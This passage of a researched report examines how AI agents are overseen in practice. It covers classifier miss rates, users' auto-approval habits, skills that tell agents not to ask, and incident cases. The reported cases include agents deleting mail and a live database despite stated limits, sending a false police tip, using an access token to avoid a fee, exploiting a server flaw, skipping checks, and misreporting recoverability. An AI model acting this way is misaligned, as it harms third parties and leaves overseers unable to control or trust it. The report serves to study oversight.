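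Sharma and colleagues also found that auto mode allowed every action they tried when the user's own message told the agent to take it, so they had to put the instruction elsewhere to get a meaningful test. This result is consistent with Anthropic's account of the misses, in which the classifier recognised the danger but allowed the action because the user seemed to have consented.

### Labelling tools before an agent uses them

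Classifying tools in advance would avoid judging every action separately. If tools were labelled by what they do, such as spending money or deleting things, a user's rule about deletion could apply to every tool that deletes. Yan tested this idea separately from the user study, using an AI model to classify tools from their names, descriptions and lists of inputs. Three people had independently labelled the same tools.

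On 100 tools not used during development, the model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of tools, and it identified the main action correctly for 90.0%. The test was hard because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. On a slightly larger set, the model again identified the main action for 90.0% of tools, compared with 78.3% for simple keyword matching, which looks for words like "delete".

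Yan then simulated a user who sets "never" for each type of action in turn. The model's labels would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to the user reduced the share wrongly let through from 14% to 11%, but raised the share wrongly stopped from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan ran ten of them through it ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs.

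Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because a label describes everything a tool can do and gives little information about a particular use of it. Yan's labeller doesn't receive the setting that determines whether a thumbnail is moved to the Trash or deleted permanently, so it has to treat both as deletion. Yan concludes that such a labeller isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

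### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unauthorised. If auto mode misses 17% of those 20, it blocks about 17 and lets about three run unflagged. If it also blocks 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless actions, that adds about 40 false alarms. Fewer than a third of the roughly 57 blocked actions would then be unauthorised.

For most work, that would be a good bargain compared with approving thousands of actions by hand. But the two rates come from different samples. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 everyday actions by Anthropic's staff, and the 17% from 52 cases in which an agent had already gone too far. No study has measured both on the same stream of real work. The 20 unauthorised actions are also an assumption, and the number that get through depends heavily on what kind of actions they are:

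| Where the miss rate comes from | Miss rate | Actions that would run, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | About 2 |
| Classifier, real overeager actions | 17% | About 3 |
| Classifier, deliberately ambiguous requests | 70.3% | About 14 |
| Paid testers, clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | About 17 |

The result also depends on what happens to the blocked actions. A deployer could send all 57 to a person, who would quickly release the 40 harmless ones. But if that person approved unauthorised actions as often as Yan's model-review group did, they would also release about eight of the 17 that the classifier had caught. The number of unauthorised actions that run would then rise from three to about 11.

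Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering routine prompts in somebody else's project. None of these experiments gave an experienced engineer three serious changes to a system they were responsible for, with time to examine each one. Deployers who reserve consequential decisions for people usually have that kind of review in mind, and its miss rate is unknown.

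## What usage data show about delegation in practice

Companies that provide agents can record what the agents do and how users respond. These records show how often someone is there to judge an action, and how that changes over months of use, but they reveal little about how well people judge it. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the products it measures.

### A million tool calls, taken one at a time

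Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build products on its models. Claude read the context of each call and estimated how risky the action was, whether the agent had safeguards, and whether a person was involved.

0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

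The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, and the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If every task took 125 calls and ended in one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible even though every task included an irreversible action. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

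Anthropic had no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so Claude couldn't judge how steps combined. In the earlier example of the shop's 400 refunds, a grader looking at separate calls would have seen 400 small payments rather than a decision to spend $16,000. The same problem may have affected the average risk score for autonomous cryptocurrency trading, which was only 2.2 out of 10. That score may be fair for one small trade but not for a thousand. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests.

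The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's grading by hand, they found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message may appear in the record only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats these figures as upper bounds, although some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

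People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't always consequential, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving important decisions to agents. An agent can write a compiler in a sandbox without endangering anybody, while a one-line edit to a payment system could be expensive. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

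### Users decide what to do, and agents decide how

Anthropic has a fuller view of Claude Code use, because it can follow whole sessions. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100.

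This clear division of labour does not separate routine work from consequential work. Choosing a command is an execution decision whether the command lists files or deletes them. In the incident over billing access at Anthropic, the employee decided what to do, but the agent chose the role with full administrative control. People can therefore do most of the planning and still leave consequential decisions to the agent.

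The work also changed over those seven months. Deploying, configuring and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Mistakes in deployment are more likely to reach a live system than mistakes in fixing code. Some of this shift may have come from new users with different jobs, so it doesn't prove that individual users gave their agents riskier work.

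### More freedom with experience

The February study offers better evidence of scope creep. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

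The rise in auto-approval may mean that people stop checking after a while without problems. Anthropic thinks it more likely that experienced users move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. New users have less reason to interrupt, because they have already approved each step.

Some evidence favours Anthropic's reading, because it suggests that users need to intervene less often and so have good reason to relax their oversight. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

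But the recorded reasons for interrupting have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious mistakes, but most interruptions look like ordinary collaboration. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

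Monitoring also works only when there is time to intervene. A user can halt an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but can't stop an email the agent sent a second ago.

The comparison between new and experienced users has its own selection problem. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at that time, and some people may have needed a while to find the setting they preferred.

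*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The usage data can't show whether these users applied that standard, because someone who examined hundreds of actions and found no problems would be in the same group as someone who approved them all without checking.

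Agents also limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But an agent that asks many questions may still rarely ask for permission. Only 11% of Claude Code's stops were requests for approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% offered a choice between approaches.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

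Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. The low rate for prompts may reflect harmless requests rather than careless users, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 out of 100 requests if those 97 were harmless. The controlled study in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command is stronger evidence of inattention.

Users' settings are more revealing, because a broad setting removes the chance to judge later actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for typed commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that let an agent do nearly anything. If those are percentages of all active users, about 48% had a very broad rule. If they are percentages only of users who had written a rule,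 the figure is about 24%. Anthropic doesn't make clear which it means. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a typed command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask", but they wrote their rules before any prompt had interrupted them. Programmers using Claude Code often write a rule after approving the same kind of command many times. Someone tired of approving a test script might allow every Python command, which also lets the agent run programs that delete files or send them elsewhere, even if the programmer never decided that deletion was routine.

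Auto mode suspends these rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. The June figures are from before auto mode became the default, so the share of sessions that begin without any checks may have fallen since.

### Borrowed instructions

A user can also loosen oversight by installing a skill that someone else wrote. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, such as a procedure for publishing a new version of a program, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language skills from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Using an automated detector, they estimated that 5.8% of the skills contained at least one line that reduced human control, such as an instruction to proceed without asking or to keep going until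 the job is done. About 17% contained a line that increased human control.

In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the instructions that loosened oversight applied unconditionally, rather than under conditions such as being in a test environment or having the user's agreement. Such instructions were also more common in more powerful skills. Among skills with wording that might concern oversight, 38.8% of those that used administrator privileges contained a loosening instruction, compared with 16.7% of the others. This was partly because the powerful skills contained more oversight language of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of a loosening instruction were still about 1.7 times as high in the powerful skills, which did not have more safeguards to offset the loosening.

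Sanko and Tian found that 93.4% of edited copies of skills kept the original's oversight instructions unchanged. Among families of near-identical skills with lines that loosen oversight, 2.4% of the families accounted for half of all copies, so a few authors influence the behavior of many other people's agents.

The study counted published files and did not measure how often agents load or follow them. A "don't ask" instruction can stop an agent from asking its own questions, but it can't remove a permission prompt that the surrounding software enforces. However, some skills include instructions for the agent to add an option that makes another program skip its confirmation step.

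### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 (something reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

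Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, they would have found harm in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto-mode sessions, making the auto-mode rate the higher of the two. The true gap could also be wider than the published one, and readers can't tell which is the case without the flagging rate for each mode.

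People may have kept manual approval on for riskier work, and those who opted into auto mode before it became the default may have been more confident with agents and better at instructing them. Either would make manual approval look worse than it is. If sessions with broad allow rules counted as manual, many of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt for approval. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode didn't make serious harm more common, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevented.

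### What practitioners say about their own habits

Independent surveys are rarer and smaller. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who work at universities, interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so the respondents don't represent all users of agents.

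Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. This is direct evidence of scope creep in people's habits, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Another said that reading them all would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

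The respondents distinguished between routine and consequential requests. About three quarters (76.6%) said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never grant administrator access (56.1%) or access to sensitive data (61.7%), but only 23.4% said they would never allow deletion.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the broad rules that Anthropic recorded. The two sets of figures come from different people, so they don't show that anyone broke their own limits. But someone could sincerely refuse an agent access to sensitive data while keeping a rule that permits that access, because the rule names a program and not what the program can do.

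Many respondents also weren't sure what their agents had done. Although 73.0% of the full sample believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

Organisations that build agents into their own products have tended to give them less autonomy. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Respondents regarded reliability as their main difficulty and deliberately limited their agents' autonomy. They may have loosened these limits since, because models can now handle much longer tasks.

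### Complaints about too much and too little asking

Users' complaints can reveal overreach that a company's own measurements miss. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, covering January 2025 to June 2026. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells agents. An AI model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected, and found 6,623 separate failures in them. Six of the 23 categories bear closely on whether agents respect limits:

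| What the user reported | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Agent departed from the expected or approved plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Agent took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Agent took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Agent bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Agent asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

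Complaints about departures from the plan were more common than complaints about work outside the task. This weakens the case for relying on plan approval, because even careful review of a plan helps only if the agent then follows the version the user accepts.

Failures to ask outnumbered needless questions by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't show that agents should ask more often, because people are much more likely to post about an unapproved deletion, which can do serious damage, than about a question that wasted a few seconds. The 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues did, however, rate needless asking as one of the least serious of these failures.

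That second study also tested whether the categories people complain about most on Reddit are the ones people experience most often. Each participant read realistic scenarios for five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. The ranking by Reddit complaints and the ranking by participants' experience had almost no correlation (0.03). The survey ranking is rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but Reddit posts are still a poor guide to how often agents overreach.

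People also complain only about problems they notice. Participants expected the most serious failures, such as taking consequential actions without asking and bypassing security controls, to be the hardest to notice. The public record probably leaves out many of these cases. Complaint data are useful for finding kinds of failure that designers hadn't considered, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many failures went unnoticed.

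People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it did, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that such failures are easy to repair. They may also have become used to failures, which would help explain why people give agents more freedom even after things go wrong.

### Authority that outgrows its purpose

Published incident reports can capture slower changes than a single complaint does. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases that draw largely on news reports. In 261 incidents, the AI system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated in the current task. In 44, permission given for one purpose gradually extended to others, and in 28 of those the system was working largely on its own.

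Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. An Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. In both cases, the original access had been reasonable, but it remained or passed to an agent after the reason for it no longer applied.

The small number of such cases doesn't mean that the problem is rare. An agent with more access than it needs doesn't make the news until it uses that access, and organisations seldom publicise mistakes they catch themselves. The collection also spans 2016 to 2026 and includes many chatbots and voice assistants, so Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how often problems occur in practice.

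The two databases also omit the facts that would be most useful to a deployer: whether there was a checkpoint before the harmful action, how many actions the system had taken since a person was last involved, and whether anyone could undo the result. The totals therefore don't show whether a deployer tried to keep consequential decisions for people and failed, or never tried.

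## Cases in which ordinary instructions led to serious actions

Detailed accounts of single incidents can supply much of what those databases leave out, such as what the user asked for, what the agent could do, and whether anything could have stopped it. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic sorted dangerous actions by why the agent takes them. The agent may be overeager, mistaken, hijacked by planted instructions, or pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not then see that last cause in practice. After an incident, deployers can seldom tell whether the agent was overeager or mistaken. They can more easily establish which safeguards failed and how. Someone may have misjudged the task as routine, the agent may have had too much access, a stated limit may have stopped working, or the agent may have worked around an obstacle.

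### Tasks that were less routine than they looked

Programmers keep separate versions of a project's code, called branches, and routinely delete old ones. Each programmer has local copies, and the team shares remote copies on a server. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches.

In an example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern to match the old ones, and issues a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the local copies, where a mistake would usually affect one person. The agent can also delete the shared copies, and doing so could destroy a colleague's work. Anthropic says auto mode would block the command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

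In another example, an agent prepared a command to post a script on GitHub's site for code snippets, to share it for debugging. Programmers often share scripts, but this one might have contained confidential information, so posting it on that site could have caused a leak.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an even vaguer instruction. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of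 the killer.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so the model had to work out which forms were harmless. The limits covered the usual kinds of consequence but not those of a false tip, which deletes nothing and costs nothing to send but can waste detectives' time and give a grieving family false hope.

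The tip had very little effect. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's controls had not caught it. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, more than ten weeks later. The police say they learned of it on October 7, and called the delay "unacceptable".

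Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The police stress that an AI system presented made-up information as though a person with knowledge of a murder had sent it. Both accounts can be true, because a detective reading the tip could not have known it was an example.

### More access than the job needed

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, built an agent for routine HR requests. During an internal security test in 2025, company staff talked the agent into changing employees' salaries. Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, described the test in an interview (Cross, 2026, *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*).

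This was a deliberate attack, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary HR request would have changed anyone's pay. But it showed that the agent had more access than its job required. The agent wasn't supposed to use the function that wrote to the pay database, but nothing prevented it from doing so. "Routine" described the requests that ServiceNow expected employees to make, although employees could type anything.

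ServiceNow now recommends listing, for every agent, the data it can reach, the tools it can use and the effects those tools can have. An agent that looks up someone's remaining holiday only needs to read leave balances. ServiceNow sells a product for supervising agents, so the advice suits it. But the advice also directly addresses the fault, because without the function that writes to the pay database, the agent could not have changed a salary, however persuasive the request.

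Amazon and its critics disagree about whether access also explains an outage at AWS. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment. AWS normally requires a second person to approve such a change, but this one did not need that approval.

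The public accounts do not give the engineers' exact instruction. If they asked for a repair, the request left open how much the agent could take down to make it. Programmers often rebuild a broken test environment from scratch because that can be quicker than finding the fault and nobody is using the environment in the meantime, but rebuilding a live service this way cuts off its customers.

Amazon publicly disputed the report. It confirmed the interruption but said it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then added safeguards,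 including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon is right that the access settings made the deletion possible, and correcting them was probably the most reliable fix. But the agent's judgment may also have been a cause. If the newspaper's account is accurate, the agent had several ways to deal with the problem and chose one that took the service down. An engineer with the same excessive access might or might not have chosen differently. Without the agent's log, outsiders can't determine how much each factor mattered.

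### Limits that existed only in words

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads work on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, as many guides advise. The agent began deleting mail anyway. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

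The instruction was clear about whether the agent could delete mail. But the agent's access to the account allowed it to, so only a sentence in the conversation protected the inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and the sentence was lost. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code.

Yue's explanation is plausible, though it is the user's own diagnosis. The agent might instead have ignored an instruction it could still read, as agents in several experiments did. Someone with the condensed conversation could check whether it still contained the instruction. If it did, a better way of condensing text would not help, because the agent disregarded what it had read.

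Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, where it had worked well. Microsoft similarly advises watching an agent for two to four weeks before letting it act alone. The trial gave Yue good reason to trust the agent's suggestions, but the test inbox was too small to trigger the failure. Permission to read mail but not delete it would have protected the real inbox and still let the agent make suggestions. Yue could have allowed deletion after reading the list.

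In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. He declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. Although the agent apparently still had this instruction, it ran a command during the freeze that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

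The agent later wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he found that he could.

If the agent did respond to empty results, it implicitly had to decide whether repairing an apparent fault counted as a change. Under Lemkin's instruction, such a repair clearly did. But the freeze was only a request to the agent, and the software did not enforce it.

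Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also started work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything, so that users could enforce a freeze with a setting instead of an instruction. Neither change requires the agent to follow instructions better, so Replit could protect its users without knowing why this agent had failed.

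### Ways around an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, as it did in Philadelphia; exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server; reaching data protected by an access token or a fee; and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages.

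Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. In one case, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the relevant data belonged to a state agency that charged for access. Claude took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and used it to query the database without paying.

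A request for statistics leaves open whether the agent should pay the fee, bypass it, find free data or come back with a question. A person would probably realise that someone with a budget should decide about the fee. The agent treated it as a technical problem and used a working token to run the query, although neither the researcher nor the agency had authorised it to use the token that way.

In a more intrusive case of the same pattern, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university-hosted tool for a scientific analysis. When it couldn't reach the tool, it found a flaw in software on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. The task sounds harmless, and it would have been if the tool had been available.

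In the other case of form submission, the Associated Press reported that a Claude model sent forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies the site as the State Department's and the forms as 20 incomplete visa applications, sent in May and August after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic did not name the agencies, so these details rest on one trade publication. If they are right, the loading failures gave the agents' task real consequences, because submitting a form on the live site, unlike in a practice environment, creates a record that an official may have to deal with.

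Anthropic's internal log includes examples from everyday programming. When a system rejected one agent's login partway through a task, the agent searched settings and configuration files for other keys instead of asking for permission. Any key it found might have been issued for a different purpose. In another case, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check.

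Skipping a check is sometimes the right thing to do, because checks break. But a failed command can mean either that the check is broken or that it has found a real problem. To know which, the agent has to find out why the check failed, and that takes longer than adding the option to skip it. The user who asked for the deployment may not know that the option exists.

In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

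In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models to confirm before a test that the task can be completed, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline. A deployer could prevent some workarounds in the same way, by checking before leaving an agent to work overnight that the drive is available, the login works and the budget covers any fees. These checks won't remove every obstacle, but they take little effort and mean that an agent less often has to choose between stopping and improvising.

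### Actions that a check stopped

Near misses show what an agent would have done without intervention. Anthropic has published three from its own use of Claude Code. Two are the attempt to publish an internal report and the choice of an administrator's role for read-only access to billing. In the third, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

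Anthropic does not give the instruction behind the third case, so it is unclear whether someone had asked for a smaller clean-up or the agent had started one on its own. The length of the session may have mattered, since an agent can lose track of which processes belong to its task. The agent evidently had enough access to attempt the shutdown. In all three cases, the agent either found a safer method after the block or checked with the user.

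These are good examples of automated review working as intended, and Anthropic published them in an announcement promoting the feature. The same log also records actions that reached their targets. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The log also records attempts to change how a live database is organised by running migrations.

A count of blocked actions would not measure near misses well either. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. In Anthropic's own earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. At that rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would contain a block. Gusto's false-alarm rate and session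 lengths may differ, so some of its blocks could well have prevented harm, but someone would have to examine them to find out how many did.

### Most cases had more than one cause

Sorting incidents by what failed first helps in choosing a remedy, but few incidents had a single cause. The sorting also requires some judgment, particularly where the people involved disagree.

| Case | Setting | What failed first | What else contributed |
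|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote branches** | Anthropic's internal use | Task misjudged as routine | Access to shared copies |
| **False police tip** | Automated test on live websites | Task misjudged as routine | Limits that did not mention forms |
| **Salary changes** | Internal security test | Access too broad | Staff deliberately persuaded the agent |
| **AWS interruption** | Ordinary deployment | Access too broad | The agent's reported choice to rebuild; no second approval |
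| **Yue's inbox** | Ordinary deployment | Stated limit apparently lost | Permission to delete; a trial that was too small |
| **Replit database** | Ordinary deployment | Stated limit not enforced | Access to live data |
| **Unpaid state data** | Anthropic's internal use | Agent worked around an obstacle | A usable token on a public page |
| **Skipped deployment check** | Anthropic's internal use | Agent worked around an obstacle | An option that let the agent skip the check |

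Excessive access contributed to most of these cases, including several where something else failed first. This supports Amazon's emphasis on permissions and is encouraging for deployers, who can change an agent's access more easily than its judgment. Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox, and a separate development database would have protected Lemkin's data.

Narrower access would have helped less in the Philadelphia case. Anyone can fill in a public tip form, and an agent that works on arbitrary webpages may need to submit some forms. Preventing the tip would have required banning all submissions, using a practice copy of the web, or adding a check that recognised this form's purpose. The branch clean-up is similar, because a programmer who asks for help with shared branches has to give the agent access to them.

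The cases also include several of the mechanisms that make a task's name a poor guide to its steps, such as choices left to the agent, changes in its environment and obstacles. None of the cases involves small steps that add up to a serious effect. This may only be because people notice a wiped database immediately but can easily miss the combined effect of 400 refunds that each seem reasonable.

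### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Yue's post proves that an agent told to wait can still delete mail, but not how often this happens. The failure rate could be one inbox clean-up in a million, in which case Yue was very unlucky, or one in a hundred, if most people who lose mail restore it and say nothing. As with the Reddit complaints, nobody has counted the successes or the unnoticed failures.

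The people who report incidents are also unusual. Yue works on AI alignment and Lemkin has a large audience in the software business, so both had a reason to post and people ready to repeat the story. A small accountancy firm that lost the same amount of data might tell only its clients. Companies also choose what to publish, and some of Anthropic's examples come from an article explaining why customers should use its classifier.

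A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and found three. That search left out some relevant transcripts, and in August 2026 the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic checked these for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

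Anthropic published that result on September 9, and 19 days later it discovered the false police tip from July. The tip is consistent with the result, because it was much less severe than a break-in and its transcript may not have been among those searched. Still, the number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on what it looks for. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, since most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached an outside system.

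Fixes based on known incidents are also hard to evaluate. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in its October report when it tested them. But, as with the attacks that Apollo shared, its engineers knew those cases when they built the tools.

Incidents show in detail how things go wrong, and researchers can use those details to design experiments that count successes and failures. AuthorizationBench, for example, is based on such cases. A deployer can do the same by running an agent fifty times in a harmless copy of the Replit or Yue situation.

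### Evaluations and ordinary work

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where the instructions were far from ordinary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

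The testers also counted the runs without incidents, so nine out of 43 is a true rate, about 21%. But it applies to a model that had been told to break into something, whereas an agent sorting invoices has no such instruction and usually doesn't have the same freedom.

The four incidents in Anthropic's wider search also came from cybersecurity evaluations. In an outside partner's test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic believes the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It blames the models as well as the set-up, calling their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task reckless.

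Anthropic now asks its partners to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". This is also useful in offices. If a deployer tells an agent that it is working on a test database, but someone has connected the live one, the agent has a reason to be careless. An instruction not to delete any records would still apply.

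Anthropic argues that cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. In its assessment of the four incidents, it adds that the misaligned behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is sound with respect to severity. No publicly described case from ordinary deployment involved an agent breaking into another organisation during office work.

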